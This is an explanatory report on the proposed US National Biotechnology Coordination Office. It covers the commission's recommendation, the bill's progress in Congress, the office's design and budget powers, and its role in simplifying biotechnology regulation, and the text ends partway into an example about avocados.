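# The proposed US National Biotechnology Coordination Office

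## The commission's proposal and its progress in Congress

The National Biotechnology Coordination Office (NBCO) is a proposed White House office that would write a national biotechnology strategy, oversee federal agencies' biotechnology work and budgets, and lead efforts to simplify biotechnology regulation. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law to create it.

Biotechnology is the use of living organisms, or parts of them, to make products such as drugs, seeds and industrial chemicals. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) proposed the office. Congress established the commission as a temporary advisory body in section 1091 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2022. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set US defense policy, so members often attach measures to it that might otherwise never come to a vote. The office's supporters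 have twice tried to attach their proposal to the NDAA.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) lists 12 commissioners, including four members of Congress. They are Senators Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) and Alex Padilla (Democrat, California), and Representatives Stephanie Bice (Republican, Oklahoma) and Ro Khanna (Democrat, California). Young chairs the commission. The commission can make recommendations but cannot give orders to agencies, so its influence depends heavily on these four legislators, who can introduce bills.

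NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025) draws on two years of research and more than 1,800 consultations. It makes 49 recommendations to Congress, on subjects including defense procurement, biological data and high-school teaching. The commission's stated "main recommendation" is to spend at least $15 billion over five years to draw more private capital into the sector. The coordination office is recommendation 1.1a, the first in the numbered list, and the commission's chief proposal for how the government should organize itself. Under a companion recommendation, 1.2a, Congress would require each relevant agency to name a senior official for biotechnology policy.

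### The diagnosis

The office would be part of the Executive Office of the President, a group of offices that work directly for the president and are separate from departments such as Agriculture or Energy. The group already includes the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget and oversees the agencies, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates science policy. The commission wants a separate office for biotechnology because it believes nobody is now responsible for the field as a whole.

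*Prioritize Biotechnology at the National Level*, the first chapter of the NSCEB report, describes a "jumble of strategies, investments, and committees" across the federal government. Officials handle research, regulation, manufacturing and workforce as separate issues. Companies find the system hard to navigate, and the public can see little of how it works. The commission grants that scientists and program managers in different agencies pursue a wider range of projects when each serves its own agency's mission, but they also miss chances to work together.

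According to NSCEB's *Elevate Biotechnology Across the Executive Branch*, few departments have a biotechnology leader senior enough to guide the department's work and represent it to others. A White House office would have few obvious counterparts there, so recommendations 1.1a and 1.2a belong together.

The commission contrasts this with China, whose government made biotechnology a strategic priority 20 years ago. It cites a 400-fold increase in Chinese biopharmaceutical research spending over the past decade, and a 2024 trade-group survey in which 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on China-based firms for at least some of their manufacturing. These figures are good evidence that China has risen quickly, but much weaker evidence for a coordination office, because they describe spending and manufacturing capacity and don't show whether better coordination in Washington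 would have changed the outcome. The commission itself says the United States has led in biotechnology since the 1970s, and the country did so under a government that was hardly more centralized than today's.

The commission is also inconsistent about who is ahead. NSCEB writes in the first chapter of its report that the United States still "enjoys the global lead". In the report's opening letter, Young and the vice chair, Michelle Rozo, write that the country is "falling behind in key areas", which reverses the commission's position of a little over a year earlier. Both can be true if the United States leads overall but loses ground in particular fields. But they support different degrees of urgency, and the commission has since adopted the more pessimistic view. In *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), NSCEB's review of the following year, Young and Rozo write that the United States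 "is losing". They had given policymakers three years from April 2025 to act. More than half of that time has passed, and a new office would need some of the rest just to hire its staff.

### The record in Congress

On April 9, 2025, the day after the report came out, the four members of Congress on the commission introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, as S. 1387 in the Senate and H.R. 2756 in the House. The bill would create the office, make its director the president's principal adviser on biotechnology, and add a committee of agency officials to work with the office. The Senate sent its version to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The House had already passed a narrower bill, H.R. 1326, in March 2025, to make the Departments of Energy and Agriculture coordinate joint research. According to the Congressional Research Service, that bill could meet a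 small part of the same recommendation.

The commission's defense proposals moved faster than the initiative bill. In July 2025 the House and Senate Armed Services Committees (HASC and SASC) both included many of them in their drafts of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. In Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025), Khanna welcomed the result but said much work remained on "matters that fall under the jurisdiction of other committees". The coordination office is one such matter because it involves health, farming, environmental regulation and the president's own staff, over which the Armed Services Committees have little jurisdiction.

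In September 2025, Bice submitted the text of the initiative to the House Rules Committee as an amendment to H.R. 3838, the House version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA (Bice 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*). Submitting an amendment is easy, but under the committee's rule for H.R. 3838, members could offer on the floor only those amendments printed in the committee's report. An amendment printed there would still have needed a majority in the House and a place in the final text that both chambers agreed on.

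The office was not established this way. On December 9, 2025, NSCEB announced a breakthrough for biotechnology in the fiscal 2026 act, but in a January 2026 paper on regulation it again asked Congress to pass S. 1387 and H.R. 2756 to create the office (NSCEB, 2026).

An unofficial bill tracker, wtfvote.us' *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*, lists "Hearings held" by the Senate health committee on March 19, 2026, as the latest action on S. 1387. The entry does not give the hearing's subject or any testimony about the bill. The hearing is weak evidence of progress, because a committee can attach one hearing to several bills and must still vote to send a bill to the Senate floor. The commission's March newsletter (NSCEB, 2026) reports six new bills and other legislative news from that month but does not mention the hearing.

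Bice tried again in June 2026 with an amendment to H.R. 8800, the House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA (Bice, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It was one of more than 1,100 amendments before the House Rules Committee, according to BioCentury's *House committee to vote on China investment and in-licensing restrictions* (2026). NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists it as number 466, with six co-sponsors from both parties, and records no vote on it. The committee again limited debate to the amendments printed in its report.

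The office is also not among the biotechnology provisions that the commission picked out from the two Armed Services Committees' drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. The provisions that NSCEB (2026) describes in its August newsletter are modest and military: prize competitions, access to an industrial fund, a review of whether military product specifications disadvantage biotechnology products, and a briefing on shelf-stable blood. Congress was still weighing additions to the act on December 3, according to "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls" (The Washington Sun, December 2026).

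The closest thing to progress on central coordination came in July 2026, when the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the annual spending bills, approved report language for the bill that funds the White House and several other agencies. According to NSCEB's summary, the committee recognized the importance of centralized coordination on biotechnology. It directed OMB to report a budget crosscut, which is a table adding up what all agencies spend on one subject, and to report on overlaps, gaps and ambiguities in the regulation of biotechnology products. The coordination office would share in both jobs. Only enacted text binds agencies, though they usually follow committee reports because they want good relations with the people who fund them. The commission therefore overstates the effect of such language when it says that it has the weight of law once the bill leaves committee. The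 language still matters for the argument over the office, because it would have an existing body produce some of the information that the commission complains is missing.

Set beside the commission's other proposals, the office has done poorly. The commission publishes running totals, and those for 2026 are as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Bipartisan action in Congress | Provisions signed into law | Recommendations in White House actions |
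|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 (NSCEB) | 32 provisions | 21 | 9 |
| April 1 (NSCEB) | 39 provisions and 14 stand-alone bills, reflecting 34 recommendations | 25 | 9 |
| August 1 (NSCEB) | 40 recommendations, with 32 stand-alone bills | 26 | 9 |

The commission counts a provision as signed into law if it reflects a recommendation "in full or in part", and several provisions can reflect the same recommendation, so 26 enacted provisions do not mean that 26 of the 49 recommendations have been fulfilled. "Action" is a looser measure, since members can introduce a bill that has no prospect of a vote. The initiative bill, for example, has had plenty of action but has not been enacted. The pace of enactment also slowed, with 21 provisions in law by January and only five more by August. The figure in the White House column did not change over that period.

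The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The commission ends its work in December 2026, so it will not be able to help them.

### Who wants the office

The bill's sponsors hope for different things from it. In NSCEB's press release, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Congressional Commissioners Introduce Bill* (2025), Young promises a long-term strategy that will make agencies work together more efficiently. Padilla wants lasting collaboration between agencies whose communication he calls fragmented. Bice stresses lighter regulation and leadership by private industry, and Khanna calls the bill a national security strategy. This range of goals helps to win co-sponsors, but it could cause trouble later, when a director with a small staff has to decide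 which goal comes first.

In September 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House* (Maddox, 2026) reported that Young was still calling for a biotech leader who "has the president's ear". The House BIOTech Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in the industry, included H.R. 2756 in its first slate of endorsed bills in March 2026. Bice co-chairs the caucus with Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, so the endorsement is less independent than it may seem.

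On November 10, 2026, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the sector's main US lobbying group, released BioAdvance, a seven-point plan that includes establishing a White House Office of Biotechnology (Bergeson, 2026, *BIO Releases Plan to Strengthen U.S. Biotechnology Leadership*). The release came two months after China published a new five-year plan for its own biotechnology sector. Wu (2026), in *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'*, describes the office's job as coordinating BIO's proposals and keeping them on track. *BIO Unveils Policy Blueprint to Strengthen U.S. Biotechnology*, a guide by the Michigan trade association MichBio for its members, adds that the office would coordinate a national strategy and align federal agencies.

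The White House office proposed in BioAdvance is close to what the commission wants, though its name and emphasis differ. The other six points of BioAdvance concern developing and manufacturing medicines: faster first trials in humans, better access to trials, research funding, contract manufacturing, patents and capital. The commission's office would also cover crops, industrial chemicals and military materials, and the drug industry might be disappointed if the office spent much of its time on agriculture. According to MichBio, investors who spoke to the trade press welcomed BIO's proposals but thought that progress would depend on agency staffing, leadership and incentives.

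Some sympathizers have asked for a different office or for none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coordinating the U.S. Government Approach to the Bioeconomy* proposes that OSTP set up a coordination office that would leave existing interagency committees in place. In 2026, Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company Isomorphic Labs endorsed five bills that reflect the commission's recommendations, but the initiative bill was not among them.

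The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party shares the commission's alarm about China but emphasizes different policies. In November 2026 it published *Prescription America*, a report on American dependence on China for medicines. The committee's November 24 press release, *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee's Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026), summarizes its recommendations as policies to protect US pharmaceutical innovation and to stop clinical trials from moving to China to evade American rules. That summary does not mention White House coordination. Joe Lonsdale, an investor whose endorsement the committee quotes, asks for reciprocal treatment of Chinese companies and a faster Food and Drug Administration.

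These statements contain no arguments against the office. Some express support for it or something similar, and others, such as Lonsdale's, do not mention it. The Senate bill has had no roll-call vote, so senators who doubt the idea have not had to say so, and their silence is poor evidence that they agree.

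## How the office would be set up and what it could do

Since August 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act has required the president to set up an office to coordinate a federal initiative in engineering biology, the part of biotechnology that involves, roughly, the deliberate design of organisms and biological systems. The relevant section, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§19133 Initiative Coordination*, directs the president, acting through OSTP, to designate an interagency committee. OSTP co-chairs the committee, and OSTP's director picks the other chair. The committee must write a strategic plan and update it every five years. It must also report to Congress, on the same schedule, how much each agency spends on the initiative.

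The same section requires an Initiative Coordination Office with a director and full-time staff. The office supports the committee, answers outside inquiries and helps agencies run joint funding competitions. Each year OSTP estimates what the office will cost and agrees with the agencies on their contributions. The office expires on August 9, 2032. Its work mostly concerns research and the use of research results. It has no part in approving products, and its director has no formal role in advising the president or reviewing agency budgets.

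President Biden also issued Executive Order 14081 on September 12, 2022, which created a National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative. President Trump revoked it on March 14, 2025, in *Executive Order 14236* (White House, 2025). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), he did so because the Biden order had steered federal resources to "radical biotech and biomanufacturing initiatives under the guise of environmental policy" (quoted in Bergeson and Hutton, *President Trump Revokes 2022 EO on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing*, 2025). The 2022 statute stayed in force, since a president cannot repeal a law by executive order.

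In its report, published 25 days later, NSCEB complained that earlier attempts at coordination had not kept pace with science outside government, and that none had put a senior official in charge of overseeing and advocating for biotechnology. It cited a 2012 bioeconomy blueprint, a National Bioeconomy Board launched in 2024, a working group on synthetic biology and a research partnership called CASA-Bio. It did not cite the 2022 statute or the Biden order in this passage. The criticism only partly fits the statute, which does call for a director, but one whose main job is to support a committee that OSTP leads.

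### The commission's design

Under recommendation 1.1a, the president would appoint a director to serve as principal adviser on biotechnology. The director would manage a small staff, which would run both the coordination office and a new interagency committee. NSCEB gives the director seven main duties:

- write and maintain a national biotechnology strategy
- assess what emerging biotechnologies mean for national security
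- give long-term guidance on research and development
- simplify the regulation of biotechnology products, together with the regulatory agencies
- support partnerships with universities and companies through an economic development consortium
- identify gaps in the federal workforce's skills and training
- run a public website, biotech.gov, with research opportunities and guidance on regulation

The office would also send Congress an annual report on federal biotechnology work, the money spent on it and the office's plans for the following year.

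The commission recommends that the director also serve as a principal assistant director inside OMB, to "oversee biotechnology-related budgets" across the government. This could let the director take part in OMB's decisions rather than only offer advice from outside. The commission doesn't explain how far the director's authority at OMB would extend, or what would happen if other OMB staff disagreed.

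The office would sit in the White House but get its money and administrative support through the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. The commission expects this to keep staffing and resources steady. It says the model has a precedent, and its endnote cites the 2024 budget supplement of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research program that spans many agencies and has its own coordination office. That office is a reasonable precedent for a small staff that serves many agencies, but a poor one for a director with a post in the Office of Management and Budget, because the agencies in the initiative keep control of their own nanotechnology budgets.

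Quantum technology supplied another model. In *Additional Considerations* (2025), NSCEB praises the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, which connects companies with government, and proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology establish a similar body for biotechnology. That body would begin with work that combines biotechnology and AI. The commission borrows the quantum program's link to industry but does not discuss how well that program coordinates agencies.

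In its budget table, the commission allots the office $32 million over five years, or $6.4 million a year. That is about 0.2 percent of what it requests for all its recommendations. If each employee cost roughly $250,000 a year including overhead, which is a guess, the office could afford about 25 people, with nothing left for the website or outside contracts.

Such a small office would rely on people elsewhere to do most of the work. Under recommendation 1.2a, agencies would name senior officials with the rank of assistant secretary to act as the director's main contacts. The commission budgets nothing for these posts, presumably because agencies would give the job to officials they already employ.

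According to NSCEB, agencies currently have few officials to coordinate biotechnology. The Agriculture Department has one person to do so across its research, regulation and trade work. The Defense Department has a principal director for biotechnology, with no counterparts in the Army, Navy and Air Force, which hold most of the money. The commission proposes raising the post to deputy assistant secretary and creating three more at that rank, one for each service. All four would still rank below the official who would represent the department under recommendation 1.2a. The commission also wants Congress to give a legal basis and regular funding to an Energy Department office that coordinates emerging technologies.

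### What changed in the bill

The commission left Congress free to pass a new law or amend an old one, and members of Congress have tried both. The initiative bill would create a free-standing law, as would the amendment that Bice offered in 2025, which had the same 13 agencies and funding. Bice's June 2026 amendment would instead insert the office into the 2022 statute on engineering biology.

| | Commission's report | Initiative bill | June 2026 amendment |
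|---|---|---|---|
| Director | President appoints | President appoints within 180 days, without Senate confirmation | Same as the bill |
| Role in agency budgets | Joint post inside OMB | Advises the director of OMB | Same as the bill |
| Agencies | 12 outside the Executive Office | 13, and the director can add more | 8, with no power to add more |
| National strategy | Director writes it | Director and committee write it jointly within two years, then at least every five | Same as the bill |
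| Money over five years | $32 million | $132 million | No amount |
| Industry consortium | Yes | No | No |
| Time limit | None stated | Shrinks to a secretariat after 20 years | Same as the bill |

The initiative bill dropped the joint OMB post. Instead, the director may "advise" the head of OMB "for the purposes of tracking and adjusting agency spending". OMB would not have to follow the advice or reply to it. The commission's two-page summary, *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (NBIA)*, matches parts of the bill to recommendations 1.1a, 1.2a and 2.1a but doesn't mention this change, so someone who read only the summary could easily think that the bill carried out recommendation 1.1a in full.

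The director would also have to share control of the interagency committee. It would have three co-chairs: the director and two members whom the other agencies' representatives elect, normally for two-year terms. The director and the committee would write the strategy and the annual reports together. This gives agencies a reason to take part and makes it harder for them to disown the result. It also makes it easy for them to weaken anything that threatens their own programs, and the bill has no procedure for settling a dispute over the strategy. (It does have one for disputes over regulation, in which OMB takes over.)

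The House and Senate texts of the bill both direct the president to appoint the director. Neither its sponsors nor the commission ask for Senate confirmation. A president could fill the post quickly, which suits a 180-day deadline. But senators would not get to question a nominee about priorities, and the director would lack the standing that Senate confirmation gives many of the assistant secretaries the director would deal with.

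The bill's $132 million is $100 million more than the commission requested for the office. The commission budgeted exactly $100 million for recommendation 2.1a, on simpler regulation, so the sponsors probably added the two figures together. The commission listed the Executive Office and three regulators (the Agriculture Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Environmental Protection Agency) as involved in that recommendation. But the bill authorizes the whole $132 million for NSF to administer the office and the initiative, and nothing specifically for the regulators who would have to write new rules.

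These sums are authorizations, which allow Congress to provide money in a later spending law. The first $22 million was for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, so passing the bill unchanged now would authorize at most $110 million.

NSF could appoint the office's employees outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the president's salary, currently $400,000. That could attract scientists and lawyers from industry. But the bill gives both NSF and the office's director the power to appoint staff and set their pay, and it doesn't specify who prevails if they disagree.

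The bill provides better oversight of the office than the commission's recommendation, which asked only for an annual report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would begin a review within three years of enactment and report within four, then repeat the process every five years. After 20 years, the office would hand most of its powers to the interagency committee and other agencies and serve only as a secretariat.

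### The June 2026 amendment

Bice's amendment adds four sections to the 2022 statute but leaves the existing section on coordination in place, although it could have merged the old office with the new one. If Congress passed it as written, the law would call for two coordination offices, at least until the older one expires in 2032. It would also call for both a strategic plan and a national strategy.

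The amendment doesn't make clear whether there would be two committees. It tells the president to designate a committee that the new director co-chairs with two elected members, but it defines "Interagency Committee" by pointing to the 2022 section, under which OSTP co-chairs the committee. The initiative bill has the same definition, but there it refers to a section that the bill doesn't contain, so it is probably left over from an earlier draft. The error matters more in the amendment, because the section exists and OSTP could use it to claim a chair. The amendment's deadlines are also ambiguous, because they run from the enactment of "this Act", which could mean August 2022 once the text is inside a 2022 law. Congress could fix both problems with a few words.

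The amendment drops five of the 13 agencies: the Departments of Homeland Security, the Interior and State, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of the US Trade Representative. It does not reduce the coordination office's duties to match. The office would still fill gaps in counterintelligence without the intelligence director's office on its committee, and would still coordinate commercial diplomacy without the State Department or the trade representative. The sponsors may have wanted fewer congressional committees to have jurisdiction over the bill, since the House sent the original to five.

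The amendment also changes the agencies' own duties. The initiative bill gives every participating agency the same long list, from research and data to regulation and biosecurity (protection against the theft, misuse or release of dangerous biological materials). The amendment gives each agency its own short list, mostly concerning research. The Agriculture Department, for example, would support biotechnology research through three of its existing research bodies. Short lists are easier to carry out and audit. But the amendment drops the explicit duty to name an official to lead each agency's biotechnology work, leaving only one part of recommendation 1.2a, a seat on the committee for someone at assistant-secretary level.

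NSCEB nevertheless lists the amendment as covering recommendations 1.2a and 6.2a. The claim about 6.2a is hard to support, because that recommendation asks the State Department to help develop international norms and standards, and the State Department is not among the eight agencies.

### One budget request, from start to finish

An example shows the difference between overseeing a budget and advising on it. Suppose the Energy Department wants $50 million for research on microbes that recover metals from mine waste, and the director believes the Defense Department is already paying for much the same work.

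The request begins inside the Energy Department, where the energy secretary would decide what to ask for. The director could call a meeting of the interagency committee, raise the overlap with the department's representative and appeal to the national strategy. But the initiative bill requires agencies to carry out the parts of the strategy that apply to them only in ways consistent with their own missions, which gives the department broad grounds to refuse.

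In the fall the department sends its request to OMB, whose staff review it and send back a decision. Under the commission's original design, the director would be inside OMB and could press for a smaller figure or a joint program during the review. This is the only step at which the director might change the figure directly, and the head of OMB could still overrule the change. Under the bill or the amendment, the director could instead send OMB a memo.

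If the Department of Energy appeals, the dispute may reach the president. The director could make the case to the president as principal adviser on biotechnology, but the energy secretary, who sits in the cabinet, could also argue the department's side.

Congress then decides how much to provide and may ignore the president's figure. The director's influence at this stage would come from the annual report and the strategy, which must include a five-year cost estimate for urgent work that no agency is doing. Under the bill, both documents would go to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Neither committee writes the spending bills, so the documents would not go directly to the members who do.

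Once the Energy Department has its $50 million, it chooses the projects. The director could help the two departments run a joint competition if both were willing, but could not move money from one to the other. The director could spend only the office's own funds.

All of this assumes that the director can find the overlap. The budget crosscut that House appropriators requested from OMB would help only a little, because agency totals would not show that two departments were paying for similar microbes. Someone would still have to compare the projects. The totals would also depend heavily on what agencies count as biotechnology. The bill's definition covers the "direct or indirect use of living organisms", which could include most medical research and a good deal of farming.

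The 2022 statute already calls for spending figures on engineering biology, but only every five years. The bill would add a broader accounting to the annual report. If Congress mainly wants to track this spending, a regular budget crosscut from OMB would be cheaper than a new office.

### Duplication, neglect and money

The objections that follow are inferences from the laws and bills and do not come from named critics.

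The office could duplicate OSTP's work. The 2022 statute already puts OSTP in charge of a committee, a plan and a coordination office, and none of the versions before Congress repeals it. In report language that NSCEB summarizes, appropriators also direct OSTP to report within 120 days on the resources needed to establish a National Biotechnology Initiative in the Executive Office. The 2022 initiative is about research, while the commission's proposed office would also work on regulation, security, trade and manufacturing. That difference justifies a wider mandate, but not two offices. Congress could avoid the duplication by moving the 2022 office's duties and staff into the new one, but the sponsors have not proposed this.

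The office would also depend on the president's interest. Biden's order lasted 30 months, which is a good argument for creating an office by law, because a later president could not abolish it by signing an order. Congress did this in 2022 for a pandemic preparedness office in the White House. But Young wants a biotechnology leader the president listens to, and a law cannot guarantee that. The initiative bill sets no penalty for missing the 180-day deadline and no fixed term for the director, and a president could leave the job empty or give it to someone with no influence. The auditors' first full report might come four years later.

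Funding the office through NSF might make its budget a little more secure. Under the 2022 statute, the older office relies on contributions that agencies agree to make, and an agency that loses interest can argue for paying less. A separate sum for NSF would be steadier if Congress appropriated it every year. The June 2026 amendment removes that advantage because it requires NSF to support the office but authorizes no money for it. Congress could still fund the office through a spending bill, but NSF might have to use its existing budget.

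The most serious weakness is the director's lack of power over agency spending. The commission proposed the OMB post to solve this problem, but the bill's sponsors, all members of the commission, left it out. They may have thought that OMB would resist an official with two bosses, or that one person couldn't do both jobs well. The director of National Drug Control Policy, who also works in the Executive Office, reviews agencies' drug-control budgets and certifies whether they are adequate. A similar power over biotechnology budgets would be a compromise. OMB and the president would still make the final decision, but agencies would have to deal with the director before their requests were settled. Without this power or the OMB post, the director would have to rely on persuasion to cut the duplicate spending that the commission wants gone.

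## Simplifying biotechnology regulation through the office

The commission wanted the office to rely on more than persuasion to simplify regulation. Under recommendation 2.1a, the office would help agencies agree on how to review each type of biotechnology product. If they could not agree, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews agencies' regulations, would decide.

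### The current system

Three agencies do most of the reviewing. The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) guards against threats to plants under the Plant Protection Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees drugs, food and animal feed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees pesticides, including those that crops are engineered to produce, and certain engineered microbes. Altogether, NSCEB counts more than 15 federal offices and programs with some part in the system.

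Congress has never passed a general law on regulating biotechnology products. Instead, federal agencies follow the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, a 1986 policy that directs them to apply existing laws and to judge a product by its intended use, regardless of how it was made. One product can therefore fall under several laws. An engineered insect might count as an animal drug at the FDA, a pesticide at the EPA, and a risk to plants or livestock at APHIS.

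Laws that predate biotechnology explain only part of the trouble that NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) attributes to them. Congress passed the Plant Protection Act in 2000, when American farmers were already growing engineered crops, but wrote it about pests and weeds, so APHIS has had to fit engineered plants into those categories. According to The Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025), APHIS historically treated a plant as a possible pest if the developer had used a plant pest to insert the new genes. Newer methods can work without a plant pest, so two plants with the same trait may be regulated differently because of how their developers made them, which the 1986 policy was supposed to prevent.

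### Four complaints and the evidence for them

Developers told the commission that they often don't know which agency is responsible for a product, and that the agencies' reviews overlap. They also complained that products regulators already understand still go through full reviews, and that staff shortages at the agencies cause long waits.

NSCEB gives the example of gene-drive mosquitoes, which carry a genetic element that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. The commission writes that agencies passed the developers of these mosquitoes back and forth for nearly ten years, while similar mosquitoes modified without biotechnology won approval in five. The study it cites, however, compares two companies, Oxitec and MosquitoMate, and *Global Governing Bodies*, a paper on the oversight of gene drives, points out that Oxitec's mosquito has no gene drive.

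A larger problem with the comparison is that public hostility may explain part of the five-year difference. MosquitoMate infects male mosquitoes with a bacterium that keeps their mates' eggs from hatching, while Oxitec changes the insect's genes. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* describes the two companies' sterile males as functionally equivalent but notes that the public reacted to them very differently, possibly because the bacterium seemed more natural.

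In January 2026 the commission's staff published a timeline of the engineered mosquito. The developer applied to the Agriculture Department for field trials in 2010, and the case moved to the FDA in 2011. The FDA worked on an environmental assessment until 2016. The developer applied to the EPA in 2018, and EPA-regulated field trials ran from 2021 to 2024. On these dates, the first handoff and the gap between the FDA and the EPA took about three of the 15 years. Starting again at the EPA must have added more time, but it is hard to say how much. According to *Genetically Modified Animal-Derived Products*, the FDA had cleared only a trial in one part of Florida, not the sale of the insects. The process took nine years in Brazil, which the commission presents as the better model.

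Jurisdiction was unclear, though. In 2017 the FDA issued guidance that made the EPA responsible for mosquitoes meant to shrink a population and left the FDA with those meant to interrupt disease. A company's regulator could therefore depend on what the company claimed its mosquitoes would do. Someone with authority over both agencies could probably have settled the question of jurisdiction years earlier.

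Cases like this illustrate the harm of poor coordination, but the commission doesn't estimate how much of a typical delay comes from unclear jurisdiction. To do so, it would have to compare equally novel products that needed one agency's approval with those that needed several. The commission's preferred example of success, a virus-resistant papaya, is also evidence against its diagnosis. The same three agencies reviewed the papaya in about two years in the 1990s, under the same 1986 policy and without a coordination office.

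Staffing may matter more than coordination, because a few reviewers with a growing number of applications would be slow under any system. APHIS received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year from 1992 to 2022, then 43 in 2023, though some of the increase may reflect a change in its rules during that period. Experts told the commission that the FDA had nine people working on the food safety of engineered plants and microbes, and that the EPA had six reviewing commercial uses of certain engineered microbes.

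### The commission's remedy

The office would have a deputy director for regulation, with full-time specialists in biotechnology, regulatory policy, software and communication. The agencies would keep their legal powers, but the deputy would guide them toward agreements that map a regulatory pathway, meaning the sequence of reviews, data requirements and decisions that a type of product must go through to reach the market. Each map would include expected timelines and show when one agency hands a product over to another.

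Regulators would exempt products that could have arisen naturally or through conventional methods, or at least review them faster. They would also exempt products similar to ones they had already reviewed.

For products without a clear pathway, the office would set up regulatory sandboxes, which are short supervised trials of new testing methods or review procedures. A company might propose a cheap test to replace an expensive one. The company, the office and the regulators would agree on measures of success and run the trial. If the test met the guidelines for safety and efficacy, the office would work with regulators to update the pathway. In 2024, the United Kingdom created a fund for similar projects led by its regulators.

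Developers would enter the regulatory system through biotech.gov. Each agency now has its own portal and forms, so a company may submit the same information several times in different formats. The website would collect past decisions and agreements between agencies, and eventually accept a single application for all the agencies.

Finally, OIRA would have the authority to "determine and enforce" a pathway when regulators could not reach consensus.

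Once established, the office could do some of this with only the agencies' cooperation. The rest would need further legislation, and the initiative bill provides little of it.

| Step | Possible if agencies cooperate | Needs a new law | Initiative bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway maps | Agreements on roles, timelines and data | Moving a product out of the agency that a statute assigns it to | Office negotiates agreements |
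| Exemptions | Those an agency can defend under its present statute | Broad exemptions that present statutes don't support | Agencies ease burdens, consistent with their duties |
| Sandboxes | Trials of methods that a statute leaves to the agency | Waiving a test that a statute requires | Agencies run short trials |
| Single point of entry | Guidance and public decisions in one place | Sharing confidential business data where a statute forbids it | Website within 540 days, with a single application to follow |
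| Disputes | OIRA mediates | OIRA imposes a pathway | OMB negotiates, recommends and oversees changes |

### Two court rulings

Two rulings in 2024 explain why the commission wants Congress to write exemptions into law. One concerned SECURE, a 2020 APHIS rule that exempted plants whose changes could also be achieved through conventional breeding. The National Family Farm Coalition and environmental and food-safety groups challenged the rule. On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California struck it down in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*, which restored the older rules.

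The court found APHIS's rulemaking process deficient, according to *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The commission's staff add that APHIS had not adequately considered its own record. APHIS could therefore try again with a better explanation, but the 2020 rule came after nearly 15 years of proposals, and opponents could also sue over its replacement.

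The other ruling, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The agencies that regulate biotechnology rely heavily on such readings because their statutes mostly concern other things. The decision can make it harder for an agency to defend a strained reading, whether the agency uses it to exempt a product or to regulate one. This also limits the proposed office, because the signatures of three agencies and OIRA would not protect a pathway map in court if it depended on a strained reading.

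The commission therefore asks Congress to amend the Plant Protection Act, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act. The amendments would state which agency handles each type of product and let regulators reduce review of familiar ones. The case for amendment is good, but the commission exaggerates when it writes that agencies "lack the statutory authority" to reduce regulation for well-understood products. Its staff acknowledged in January 2026 that agencies had already exempted some of these products.

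### The bill and the January 2026 papers

The initiative bill amends none of these statutes, so a regulator that believes its statute requires a full review would still have to conduct one. Within a year, the office and the interagency committee would have to publish a plan for simplifying regulation. If they could not reach "timely agreement" on a pathway, the head of OMB would negotiate one and recommend changes to rules or guidance. The bill doesn't define "timely", and it omits the word "enforce", which the commission used.

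The commission released staff papers on January 13, 2026, with 83 policy options for simplifying regulation, 30 for the whole government and 53 for medical products, plants, microbes and animals (NSCEB, 2026). The papers don't necessarily represent the commission's official positions. Under these options, the agencies would do more of the work than the 2025 report proposed. Each agreement between agencies would name a lead agency, and the others would defer to it. For example, the EPA could accept APHIS's assessment of how a plant affects other organisms instead of doing its own. The agreements would also set procedures for settling disputes and let developers challenge unreasonable delays. The agencies would run the sandboxes. The single point of entry would exclude human medical products that only the FDA regulates.

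A lead agency with a duty to decide could remove much of the need for OIRA. Congress could require a lead agency without creating the National Biotechnology Coordination Office.

The commission has not yet turned its ideas for exemptions into draft legislation. In July 2025 it gave the public about two weeks to suggest statutory reforms (NSCEB's *Modernizing U.S. Biotechnology Regulation with Stakeholder Insights*, 2025). The three drafts on NSCEB's *Legislative Drafts* page concern scientific advice for Congress and training for federal employees, and none would change the laws under which agencies review products.

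### A non-browning avocado under both systems

Regulators have already cleared apples and potatoes that don't turn brown. The commission believes that an avocado with the same trait would probably face the same lengthy process, though that depends on how the developer makes it.

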